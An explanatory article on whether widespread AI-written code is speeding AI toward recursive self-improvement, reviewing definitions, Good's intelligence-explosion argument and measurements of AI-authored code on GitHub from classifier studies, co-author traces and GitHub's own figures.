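# Whether widespread AI-written code shortens the path to recursive self-improvement

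## What is recursive self-improvement, and where does code come into it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write a large and growing part of the world's new software, and they are themselves software. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, accounted for 4.5% of the public changes on GitHub, the largest host of software projects, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* credits the company's model Claude with more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its own systems in May 2026. These facts suggest a loop in which AI writes code, developers use the code to make a better AI, and the better AI writes more or better code for the next one.

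Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. In the version that AI companies discuss, one generation of models helps produce the next, rather than a running system rewriting itself.

Writers differ on how much human help the term allows. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". In June 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard described it as a process in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself. RSI is already under way by the newspaper's definition, but not by Anthropic's. Some of the confusion in public discussion probably comes from switching between these two meanings, and it is easier to think of RSI as a matter of degree.

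### Three degrees of self-improvement

At the lowest degree of AI involvement, AI is a tool for human developers. A person decides what to build and how, and the system completes a line, explains an error or drafts a test. Some observers see little new in this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, says they compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. Those tools also helped people make later tools, without setting off runaway improvement.

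The middle degree begins when AI does most of the research tasks and people mainly direct the work. Anthropic demonstrated this in April 2026 on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from how well the weak supervisor does on its own to how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in around a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models. The problem also suited the agents because they could measure their progress with a numerical score.

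OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims a more modest step, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input, but OpenAI still intends it to work under human supervision, so even this goal falls short of the highest degree.

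Recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system designing its successor without people. No such system exists. If one did, Anthropic expects the pace of progress would depend on the available computing power and how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently, while people would move mostly to oversight and checking.

The borders between these degrees are blurry, but *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides a finer scale. It lists over sixty tasks that make up AI research and development and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work and put 26% of it at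 level 4 and none at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The ratings apply to single tasks, though, while full recursive self-improvement is a property of the whole process. A company could have all but one of the tasks at level 5 and still need people to choose what to work on.

### From Good's argument to company plans

The argument dates from 1965, when Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to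 keep it under control (reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). He declined to guess what principles the later machines would follow, since other machines would have designed them (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965).

Good's conclusion follows directly from his definition, because a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats them at designing machines. Today's systems are very good at some parts of building AI and noticeably weaker at others, a case his premise does not cover. The passage also doesn't indicate how long each round of design would take, or how much equipment and experimentation it would require. Much of the present disagreement is about these two gaps.

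*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term RSI and notes that people now associate it with AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision. That is a narrower starting point than Good's. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, counts Anthropic among several companies that focus on RSI. OpenAI, another of them, writes that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

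### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most of the frontier models discussed here are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers that are set during training. Developers write the training program and the software around it, but not the numbers themselves. An AI that writes code therefore contributes to a better model only indirectly. It writes part of the software, which then has to run, often for a long time and on expensive chips, to produce the model.

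Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at long calculations if its training examples came in a different order. So far there is no code. Someone then writes code to change how the program feeds examples to the model, along with a test that measures skill at long calculations. The team trains two small models, one with the old order and one with the new. Code starts the runs and checks for crashes, but most of the elapsed time is spent waiting for the chips to do the training. Analysing the results takes a little code for charts and a good deal of judgement about whether the difference is real and would survive in a model a thousand times larger. If the team believes it would, the change goes into the large training run, together with many others that passed the same process. Finally, developers evaluate the new model by running more test code to find out what it can do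 and whether it behaves unsafely, and people decide whether to release it.

OpenAI describes its own process similarly and adds that a failure in any part can constrain the entire loop. Nearly every step involves code, but only one consists entirely of coding. Toner and colleagues divide the work between two common jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep the runs going, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Skill at choosing the problems and experiments worth pursuing is called research taste.

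AI took on the engineering half of AI research first, as people in the field had expected. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Business Standard reports one reason given by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is that a system's proposals can be validated in games, mathematics and coding. Engineers can run a program to see if it fails, but checking whether an experiment was worth running is much harder and sometimes takes months.

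### Labour, compute and data

Progress in AI depends on three main inputs. Research labour is the thinking, programming and checking done by people or machines. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments and training runs. Data is what the models learn from.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) divides AI progress into two sources. The first is more computing power and data, used with much the same methods. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. The second is better "software", which here includes training methods, the structure of the model and techniques for obtaining good data. Better software can make a large difference. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition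 system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

An AI that writes code adds to research labour and may also add to data. Toner and colleagues describe an employee at a frontier company who used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Code-writing AI does not add chips, though it may get more out of existing ones. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

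### Repositories, commits and pull requests

Most of the evidence about AI-written code uses programmers' units. A sizable program consists of many text files, and a repository stores one project's files along with the history of every change to them. A commit is one recorded change, usually with a name, a date and a short note attached. It can correct a single spelling mistake or add ten thousand lines.

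People working on a shared project often open a pull request instead of changing the main version directly. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can read, question and send back. If the reviewers approve, someone merges the changes into the main version.

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running tests by itself. Early chatbots produced short snippets of code that a person copied into a file. An agent can take a request such as "the export button isn't working", look through the repository for the cause, change several files, run the tests, read the failure messages and try again. It may then open a pull request.

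"The share of code that AI writes" means little without a unit, such as commits or lines, because a commit can be any size. If people on a project make nine one-line commits in a week and an AI agent makes one 900-line commit, the AI-written share is 10% of commits but 99% of lines.

### The four links

Four links connect AI-written code to recursive self-improvement, and each can hold without the next. The first is the AI-written share, the fraction of code, commits or pull requests that comes from AI. The second is coding uplift, which is how many times faster programming goes with AI than without it. A high share does not guarantee a high uplift, because people may spend the time they save on checking the AI's code; Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck there. The third is research uplift, which is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances with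 AI help, including the time spent waiting for chips or deciding what to try. The last is self-sustaining progress, where each improvement speeds up the search for the next by enough to keep the process accelerating. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. Forethought considers whether the feedback from better AI outweighs these diminishing returns.

A novelist's working day shows how a link can fail. Suppose she spends one hour in five typing and the other four planning, reading and rewriting. If dictation software doubles her typing speed, five hours of work take four and a half, so she writes books about 11% faster. If the software put words on the page instantly, she would still need four hours, making her 25% faster. Every word in the manuscript would have passed through the software, but that 100% share would be almost useless for predicting when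 she will finish her next book.

Experts who disagree about the future of AI research often disagree about which link will break. Toner and colleagues found that participants at their workshop easily talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. In one picture, all the links hold, and a productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold. In another, AI automates more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive further gains, so the fourth link breaks. In a third, coding and experiments speed up, but work that AI cannot do keeps research uplift low however large the coding uplift gets. In a fourth, research moves very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people always remain involved.

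Evidence is much easier to find at the start of the chain than at the end. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code its researchers generate is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. Some reports are less cautious. Business Standard, for example, takes the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes as evidence that the feedback loop at the heart of RSI is "already running" there. This is true in the weak sense, where humans use AI as a tool, but a count of merged lines can't establish how strong the feedback is.

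## Can machine-written code be recognised from the code itself?

The share of code written by AI is the first link in the chain, and it is hard to measure for public code. Developers who copied functions from ChatGPT in 2023 usually left no note of where they came from, so any estimate for that period has to rely on features of the code itself, such as variable names, comments and layout.

Programmers who read a lot of AI-written code often feel that they can recognise it. To measure how much code is AI-written, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories, here "human" and "AI". Daniotti et al. (2026), writing in the journal Science, used one to estimate that by the end of 2024 AI was writing about 29% of the functions that US developers contributed to public projects in Python, a widely used programming language.

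### Building the classifier

A function is a block of code that does one job, such as converting a date from one format to another. It is small, but usually long enough to show a style. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint, *Who is using AI to code?*, that they kept a function only if a commit changed more than 80% of its lines. The 29% is therefore a share of new or largely rewritten functions and excludes one-line repairs to old ones.

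The classifier needed examples whose authorship was certain. For human code, the team took functions from 2018, before any capable code-writing model existed. But programming style changes over the years, and a classifier trained only on old human code might label recent human code as AI-written. So the team added later human-written functions from HumanEval, a family of programming exercises other researchers had built to test AI models. This gave them about 4,000 human functions in total.

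Daniotti's team paired each human-written function with an AI-written one that did the same job. If they had just asked a model for a few thousand functions, the human examples might have mostly dealt with databases and the AI ones mostly sorted lists, and the classifier could have scored well by learning the subject rather than the authorship. To make each pair, one language model read the human function and described in English what it did, including its inputs and outputs. Another model wrote a new function from that description alone, so that it wouldn't copy the original code. Earlier researchers had used a single model for both steps, which Daniotti's team thought would tie the AI version too closely to the original. All the models were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini).

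GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code, then turned each function into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vector reflects the symbols in the code, the comments, and a map of how values pass from one variable to another. A last layer added to the model learned to convert the vector into a probability that AI wrote the function. The team trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest.

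On those test examples, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.96. This means that when one AI-written function and one human-written function are picked at random, the classifier gives the AI-written one the higher score about 96% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1.

The AUC of 0.96 measures how well functions are ranked across all possible cut-off scores, not the share sorted correctly. Sorting them requires choosing a cut-off, which will miss AI code if it is too strict and flag human code if it is too loose. The AUC does not show which mistakes a given cut-off will produce. The test functions also came from the same procedure as the training functions, so 0.96 is something of a best case for code that people write, paste and patch in ordinary projects.

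The team then ran the classifier on 5 million functions extracted from 31 million commits made from 2019 through 2024. The commits came from 100,097 developers in the United States and from random samples of 2,000 developers a year in each of five other countries.

### Who was using AI by the end of 2024

The AI-written share of Python functions in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% in the last quarter of 2024, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where most of the team works. The share rose fastest after the preview of GitHub Copilot (a tool that completes code as a programmer types), the launch of ChatGPT, and the release of GPT-4 and similar models.

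France stood at 24%, Germany at 23% and India, after a late start, at 20%. Russia reached 15% and China 12%. Some of this gap probably exists because OpenAI and Anthropic block users in both countries, although many people get around the block. The Chinese figure is also less reliable than the others because the study did not cover Gitee, a Chinese rival to GitHub.

In the United States, new GitHub users used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%. The team found no difference between men and women.

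Although the paper appeared in January 2026 and its abstract uses the word "currently", its data end more than a year earlier, before coding agents came into wide use. The figures show how quickly the first generation of tools spread, but they don't support using 29% as today's share.

### More AI, slightly more output

Daniotti's team also asked whether developers produced more when they used more AI. They compared each developer with the same person in other quarters and allowed for trends that affected everyone. An increase from no AI-written functions to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits per quarter. The rise was about the same for commits that touched several files and for commits that added new libraries (packages of ready-made code).

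Senior developers accounted for the entire increase in commits. Among them, the same amount of AI use was associated with 6.2% more commits. The team found no statistically significant effect among early-career developers, who used AI more. The team suggests that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

The gap between the 29% share of AI-written functions and the 3.6% rise in commits matters for whether a larger share of AI-written code means faster development. If developers had kept writing as many functions as before and AI had added its own on top, the total would have risen by about 41% (29/71). Commits and functions are different units, so the comparison is rough, but most of the AI-written functions seem to have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

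There is reason to think 3.6% is too low. Daniotti and colleagues estimated each developer's AI use from a handful of functions at a time, eight in the preprint, so the measured rate varies a good deal even if the true rate is steady. This noise makes the effect of AI use on output look smaller. When they averaged over more functions, the estimated effect grew.

The bias could also run the other way. A developer who starts a new project may write a lot of code that month and use AI for the routine parts, in which case the new project explains both the AI use and the commits. The authors concede that their design is not ideal for identifying causes. Commits are also a crude measure of output, and the authors left code quality to future research. Experiments comparing programmers who were given AI tools with others who were not point to larger gains, which the authors put at 6.0% to 15.7% for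 the same level of use, still far below 41%.

The paper also estimates that the effect is worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the United States. That is 3.6% of the estimated $637 billion to $1,063 billion that employers there spend each year on the labour that goes into coding. The estimate assumes that the extra commits are as valuable as the rest and that the gains in other programming languages match those in Python. If the gains exist only in Python, the estimate falls to $4 billion to $6 billion.

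### How errors distort a share

No classifier of this kind is perfect, and its mistakes do not cancel out. Two rates describe them. The detection rate is the fraction of AI-written functions that the classifier flags as AI. The false alarm rate is the fraction of human-written functions that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what a researcher will see:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

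Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 10%. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 functions, the true share is 5%. The classifier catches 45 of those 50 but also flags 95 of the 950 human-written functions, so the observed share is 140 in 1,000, or 14%. The other rows below use the same two rates.

| True AI-written share of functions | Observed share |
|---|---|
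| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 29% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 100% | 90% |

Low shares are overestimated and high shares underestimated, so growth looks smaller than it is. When the true share rises almost sixfold, from 5% to 29%, the observed share only slightly more than doubles. Even a sample of five million functions does not correct this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a 10% false alarm rate.

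Subtracting the false alarm rate from the observed share, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, gives the true share. In the invented example, the observed 14% becomes 4% after the subtraction, and dividing that by 80% gives the true 5%. Daniotti and colleagues apply this correction throughout, using rates they measured on functions of known authorship, so their 29% is already corrected.

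The correction works for a large group of functions, but it can't make the classifier's verdict on a single function reliable. In the example with a true share of 5%, the classifier flagged 140 functions, 95 of which people had written. A manager who used it to catch employees relying on AI would be wrong about roughly two in three flagged functions. At a true share of 29%, the error rate would fall to roughly one in five, which is still a poor basis for accusing anyone.

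### A check from before the tools existed

Old code can be used to check these estimates. In 2019 hardly anyone could have had a capable model write a Python function, so anything the classifier flags in that year's code is a false alarm. If the corrected share for those years came out at 8%, the rates used to correct it would be wrong. In the preprint, the American share starts at 0% in 2020, as it should.

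The productivity estimate could be biased if the classifier tends to flag the style of especially busy programmers, because "AI use" and output would then be linked even where nobody used AI. The team tested this by repeating the analysis on data from before 2022 only, where such a bias would also produce a link. None of the links in the early data was statistically significant, although one was borderline, and the estimate for commits was negative. The test could have missed a modest bias because the early data has only about 61,000 observations for commits, against 287,000 in the full analysis, but such a bias is unlikely to be the main source of the 3.6%.

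Old code can't show how human style has changed since it was written. Programmers who use AI tools every day may pick up features of AI-written code, such as a comment above every step or longer variable names. The code they write themselves would then cause more false alarms in 2024 than in 2019, and the corrected share would be too high. The later HumanEval functions partly address this, but solutions to short exercises differ from the code in a working project.

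### Newer models and human editing

A classifier learns to recognise code from particular models at a particular time. Daniotti's team trained theirs on code from three OpenAI models, but developers in 2024 could also use others, including Anthropic's Claude. The team also tested it on code from newer models. The study's replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), include results for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, as well as for code from real conversations with chatbots. Daniotti's team write that the classifier still recognises such code, "albeit with somewhat lower accuracy", and that retraining it on the newer models' output helps.

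Even a small loss of accuracy can distort estimates of AI use. Suppose the detection rate falls from 90% to 70% because developers have switched to models that weren't in the classifier's training data, while the false positive rate stays at 10%. If AI really wrote 80% of the functions, the classifier would flag 58% of them, and a researcher who still corrected with the old detection rate would estimate 60%. AI use would seem to level off while it was still climbing. To avoid this, researchers would have to collect fresh samples from every popular model and remeasure the error rates, probably several times a year.

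Edited code is harder to classify. Every training example is wholly human or wholly AI, but in practice a developer may accept a suggestion, rename the variables, delete half the comments and rewrite the part that failed. An AI system may also rework a function that a person wrote, and an agent that has read the rest of the project can match its style. It is unclear how such mixed functions should be labelled. The team describe their target as code written with "substantial AI assistance", but "substantial" has no exact threshold. Another team could reasonably choose a different threshold and get a different share of AI-written code from the same functions.

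### Comments that credit AI

Some developers label AI-written code with a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT". Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, searched for such comments in Python and JavaScript files on GitHub. They used 480 search phrases that combined 16 names of AI tools and models with verbs such as "generated", "suggested" and "written". After filtering, they had 35,361 comments from almost 13,000 repositories, dated December 2022 to March 2026. In one comment, a developer credits Copilot with the idea for a flag that marks the end of a download queue.

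A comment like this is better evidence about a particular piece of code than a classifier's score, but it isn't proof. While assembling a sample of 500 comments to read by hand, Al Mujahid and colleagues threw out 173 false matches, including code by a human programmer named Claude.

These comments are close to useless for measuring the share of code written by AI. Most people who use AI have no reason to announce it, and those who do may differ from the rest. GitHub's search also returns at most 1,000 files for each phrase, so the most common phrases can reach that limit, which would hide a rising trend. The number 35,361 is the size of a collection and does not estimate how often developers used AI.

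The comments are much better evidence of what people used AI for. In 387 of the 500 cases AI had written an implementation, and in 50 it had mainly supplied knowledge or an idea. Across the whole collection, plain code generation became relatively less common over time, while improving existing code and help with concepts became more common. The authors interpret this as a change in how developers work with AI. It could also be a change in what developers think is worth mentioning, because few will bother to label a function as AI-written once that is normal.

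For nearly 13,000 pieces of the labelled code, Al Mujahid and colleagues also found a later commit that changed the same lines, often to tidy the code, connect it to other features or fix a bug. This is relevant to the editing problem because people or other AI tools have probably edited much of the AI-written code in a mature project since it was added.

### A sudden change of vocabulary

A pull request usually comes with a description in ordinary English, which has a style too. The programmer Louis Abraham had a program sort these descriptions into eight groups by their wording, without telling it what to look for. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber (2026), who writes about technology on the site Daring Fireball, thinks the project shows how repetitive Claude's word choice is.

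A change that large in 18 months is hard to explain without AI. But Abraham's method used no examples of known authorship, so its detection and false alarm rates are unknown, and the 45% can't be corrected the way Daniotti's team corrected their share. Abraham also doesn't claim to have identified Claude's writing. The group is a set of texts with similar vocabulary, and its growth alone doesn't show what caused it.

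Abraham's group is probably a poor measure of how much code AI writes. The *Science* estimate was that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024, but Abraham's group stood at 1.0% a few weeks later. Although the two projects cover different people and different kinds of text, such a large gap suggests that the group captures something narrower than AI use. It may reflect the style of newer models, or developers starting to let agents write the descriptions as well as the code.

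The vocabulary of a single pull request description is weak evidence of who wrote the description or the code. A person can write the code by hand and ask an AI system for the description, or do the reverse. People also pick up words from the tools they use all day, and the words in question existed before the tools did. A person in 2024 or an AI system in 2026 could have written the same description in the group.

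The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern when it tracked stylistic marks across the web. Words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from about 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to about 26 a year later, then stayed near that level until 2026. Em dash use hardly changed at first, then roughly doubled between mid-2024 and the start of 2026. Pew cautions that such marks alone do not show that AI wrote a given text. The difference in timing suggests that each mark is partly specific to one generation of models, so a fixed list of telltale words would miss later growth in AI-written text.

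AI companies could get around this by adding a watermark deliberately. Gruber notes that Anthropic says Claude will start using SynthID-Text, a watermarking method from Google. This kind of watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which readers won't notice but a detector can look for. It needs places where several words would work equally well. English prose has plenty of them, but the next symbol in a line of code is often the only one that works, so a watermark would probably be easier to find in a pull request's description than in its code.

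## How much activity on GitHub now comes from coding agents?

Code from coding agents is easier to count than code from earlier chatbots, because many agents add their names to their work. Researchers can search for those names instead of judging the style of the code.

### The traces that agents leave

The most useful trace of coding agents is the co-author line, which appears at the end of a commit message and credits someone besides the person making the commit. Programmers have long used it to credit each other. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude, unless the user has switched this off. Some other agents, such as GitHub's Copilot agent, work from their own accounts, so they appear as the author of the commit or pull request.

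Developers also write standing instructions for agents, such as how to run the project's tests, in configuration files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A developer who keeps such a file private may still reveal that it exists by naming it in .gitignore, a list of files to leave out of the shared repository.

Any of these traces can be missing. Users can disable or delete the co-author line, and it can get lost when some projects squash a pull request's commits into one before merging. Tools that only complete code as a person types leave no trace, and outsiders can't search private repositories. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), which ranks agents by their visible output, therefore warns that every figure is a minimum.

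*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), a scan of 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most widely used software packages, gives an idea of how much each trace of AI use misses. Over one year, 687 of the repositories had at least one commit with an AI mark, and 353 had a configuration file for agents. Only 228 had both. Searching only for configuration files would have missed two thirds of the repositories with marked commits.

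False matches also occur, but they are easier to fix. Some "Assisted-By" lines in the scan credited a human programmer and had to be discarded. The scan also nearly attributed 273 AI marks from a blockchain project to an unrelated nine-year-old tool, because the project had taken over the tool's old address.

Trace counts underestimate how often people use agents, but they can overstate how much of the marked work the agents did. If a person writes 200 lines, asks an agent to fix one of them and lets it make the commit, the whole commit carries the mark. The amount of code in marked commits is therefore not a lower bound on how much code agents wrote.

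### Commits in open-source projects

In one count of this kind, reported by The Next Web, Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits in mid-March 2026, up from 0.7% in late September 2025.

The lowest figure comes from RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, in which the analyst Stephen O'Grady examined about 24,000 commits to 15 important projects in the first half of 2026. Fewer than 1% named an AI tool as co-author or came from an agent's account. Two projects supplied 73% of these commits, and almost half the projects had none. O'Grady had deliberately favoured projects in C, an old language common in basic infrastructure, and he expected the true level of AI use to be higher.

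The scan of 5,682 repositories found 4.13% over the same six months. Its author then worked out where the difference came from, by applying RedMonk's rules to the larger sample and the scan's broader rules to RedMonk's 15 projects:

| Repositories | RedMonk's two kinds of trace | All four kinds of trace |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 projects | 0.54% of commits | 1.05% of commits |
| 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages | 3.57% of commits | 4.13% of commits |

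Searching for more kinds of agent traces raised the estimate by about half a percentage point in both samples, while changing the sample raised it by three points. Most of the difference between the two analyses therefore comes from which projects they sampled rather than how they identified agents.

Agent use also varies widely between projects, which the averages don't show. Ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marked commits in the larger sample, and the typical active repository had none all year. NuGet, a collection of packages for Microsoft's .NET programming platform, had a high share of 6.84%, but almost all of it came from repositories that Microsoft runs. Without them, the share was 0.88%.

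The monthly share in the larger sample rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. O'Grady points out that growth like this could come partly from tools starting to label their commits, as well as from more use. The details suggest that at least the steepest part of the increase reflects more use. Commits with a Claude Code co-author line went from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while those with a Copilot line went from 1 to 2. If projects had generally become more willing to disclose AI, the counts for other tools should have risen too. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February, which could explain a rise in use. But a change in how Claude Code signs its commits could produce the same pattern, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

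Nearly all of the increase came from commits that credit an AI system as a helper. Commits from agents' own accounts ended the year where they started, at about 0.4%. The account on a commit is poor evidence of how closely a person supervised the work, because Claude Code usually commits under its user's name, however long it has worked alone. The low figure therefore doesn't show that autonomous agents contribute little.

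### Pull requests

Across a million critical open-source repositories, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026).

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks public pull requests more broadly and found an agent's mark on 32.5% of its sample in late September 2026. On 31 October, the share was only 21%. Part of the fall may be real, since the weekly count for Claude Code had just dropped by 16%, but such a large change in five weeks suggests that the percentage depends heavily on the sample and the day. The counts for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are also estimates, while those for agents with their own accounts are exact.

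On that October day, 19.8% of public pull requests were marked as involving Claude, which leaves very little of the agent total for all other agents combined. Much of what outsiders know about agents on GitHub therefore depends on one product's co-author line. If Anthropic stopped adding that line by default, the measured share would fall sharply even if nobody changed how they work.

### Whole projects

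Another measure is the share of projects that use agents at all. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimated this share at 22.20% to 28.66% on 21 February 2026. The same team's earlier estimate, reported in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues repeated the analysis in early April and added newer projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports traces of agents in 26% to 33% of the older projects and in 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects started after August 2025.

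An estimated 72% to 76% of the newer projects used coding agents, and the higher figure is a reasonable attempt to include projects where agents left no traces. Of the newer projects, 7,680 had a configuration file for an agent or named one in .gitignore. Another 1,510 had no such file but showed an agent in their commits or pull requests. Together these make 9,190 projects, or 72%, which is the lower estimate. Only about 73% of the projects with files also showed an agent in their commits, so commits miss about a quarter of known users. If commits miss the same fraction of users among projects without files, the 1,510 represent about 2,062 projects (1,510 divided by that 73%), which raises the total to 9,742, or 76%.

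The assumption could easily be wrong. Developers who prefer to hide their use of AI may be among those without a configuration file, and they would also be the most likely to remove co-author lines. In that case, even 76% would be too low.

However, the newer projects are not a fair sample of new software. To qualify, a project needed at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 "stars" (similar to bookmarks or likes). A project only a few months old is much more likely to have reached that size if an agent wrote much of the code. Many of the newer projects are also about AI agents, so their developers were probably already keen users of them.

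A project counts as using an agent if it has even one marked commit, so Robbes and colleagues also measured the share of commits that were AI-assisted. Among projects with traces of agent use, the median share was close to 30% in newer projects and about 10% in older ones. Agents have evidently become routine in many new projects, while most established projects that use them do so for a minority of commits.

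### GitHub's own figures

Coding agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to *Octoverse 2026*, GitHub's report on the year to the end of September. The September share amounted to 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. These figures come from the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), which gives the fullest account of the report. Unlike outside researchers, GitHub can see inside private repositories.

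GitHub counts a pull request as agent-started if it can detect that an agent produced the first draft. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that this count is again a lower bound and does not measure the share of lines written by agents. A person may have rewritten the draft completely before anyone merged it.

If the 110 million pull requests that agents started in September were six times the March number, agents started about 18 million in March. That was 17% of all pull requests that month, so the total was about 108 million. In September, the agents' share was more than 40%, so the total was less than 275 million.

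| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that agents started | about 18 million | 110 million |
| Pull requests without a detected agent | about 90 million | up to 165 million |
| All pull requests | about 108 million | up to 275 million |

So agents' pull requests added to the others and did not simply replace them. The number of pull requests without a detected agent very likely grew, though "more than 40%" is too imprecise to show by exactly how much. That number would have stayed at 90 million only if the agents' share in September had been 55%, and GitHub would hardly have described that as "more than 40%".

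People probably did not write all those extra pull requests by hand. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) gives an average of 47.5 million new pull requests a month for the year to August 2025, with hardly any from agents. By September 2026, the number without a detected agent could have been more than three times as high, although GitHub's count of developers had grown only from 180 million to 225 million. The most likely explanation is that many of these pull requests involved AI that GitHub could not detect. Other things may have contributed, such as "stacked" pull requests, a feature from July 2026 that helps developers split a large change into several small ones. More than 264,000 people had used it by September.

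Developers also merged most pull requests that involved agents. In February, they merged 83% of these within two weeks, compared with roughly 86% of other pull requests. By September, the share had risen to 90% for those involving agents and had not changed for the others. Agents' work also went beyond trivial edits, since 87% of the pull requests involving them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

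A merge is a weak sign of quality, however. On a shared project, a second person usually reviews a change before it is merged, but someone working alone can ask an agent for a feature and merge it a minute later. About 55% of all commits since June 2026 went to new repositories, many of which probably have only one developer. The merge rate may be higher partly because agents now do more of their work in repositories where nobody else reviews the changes.

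### Why the shares differ so much

The estimates of AI's share run from below 1% to 76%, and most of them are compatible with each other.

| Source | Unit | Which projects | Date | Share with AI traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | Commits | 15 important open-source projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| The Next Web (Claude Code only) | Commits | Public GitHub | Late September 2025 to mid-March 2026 | 0.7% to 4.5% |
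| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | Commits | 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages | August 2025 to July 2026 | 0.48% to 5.32% |
| AI World | Pull requests | 1 million critical open-source repositories | October 2025 to May 2026 | 2% to 10% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests | Sample of public GitHub | Late September 2026 | 32.5% (21% on 31 October) |
| GitHub, via @IT | Pull requests | Public and private GitHub | March to September 2026 | 17% to over 40% |
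| *Agentic Much?* | Projects | 128,018 projects | February 2026 | 22% to 29% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects | 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | 72% to 76% |

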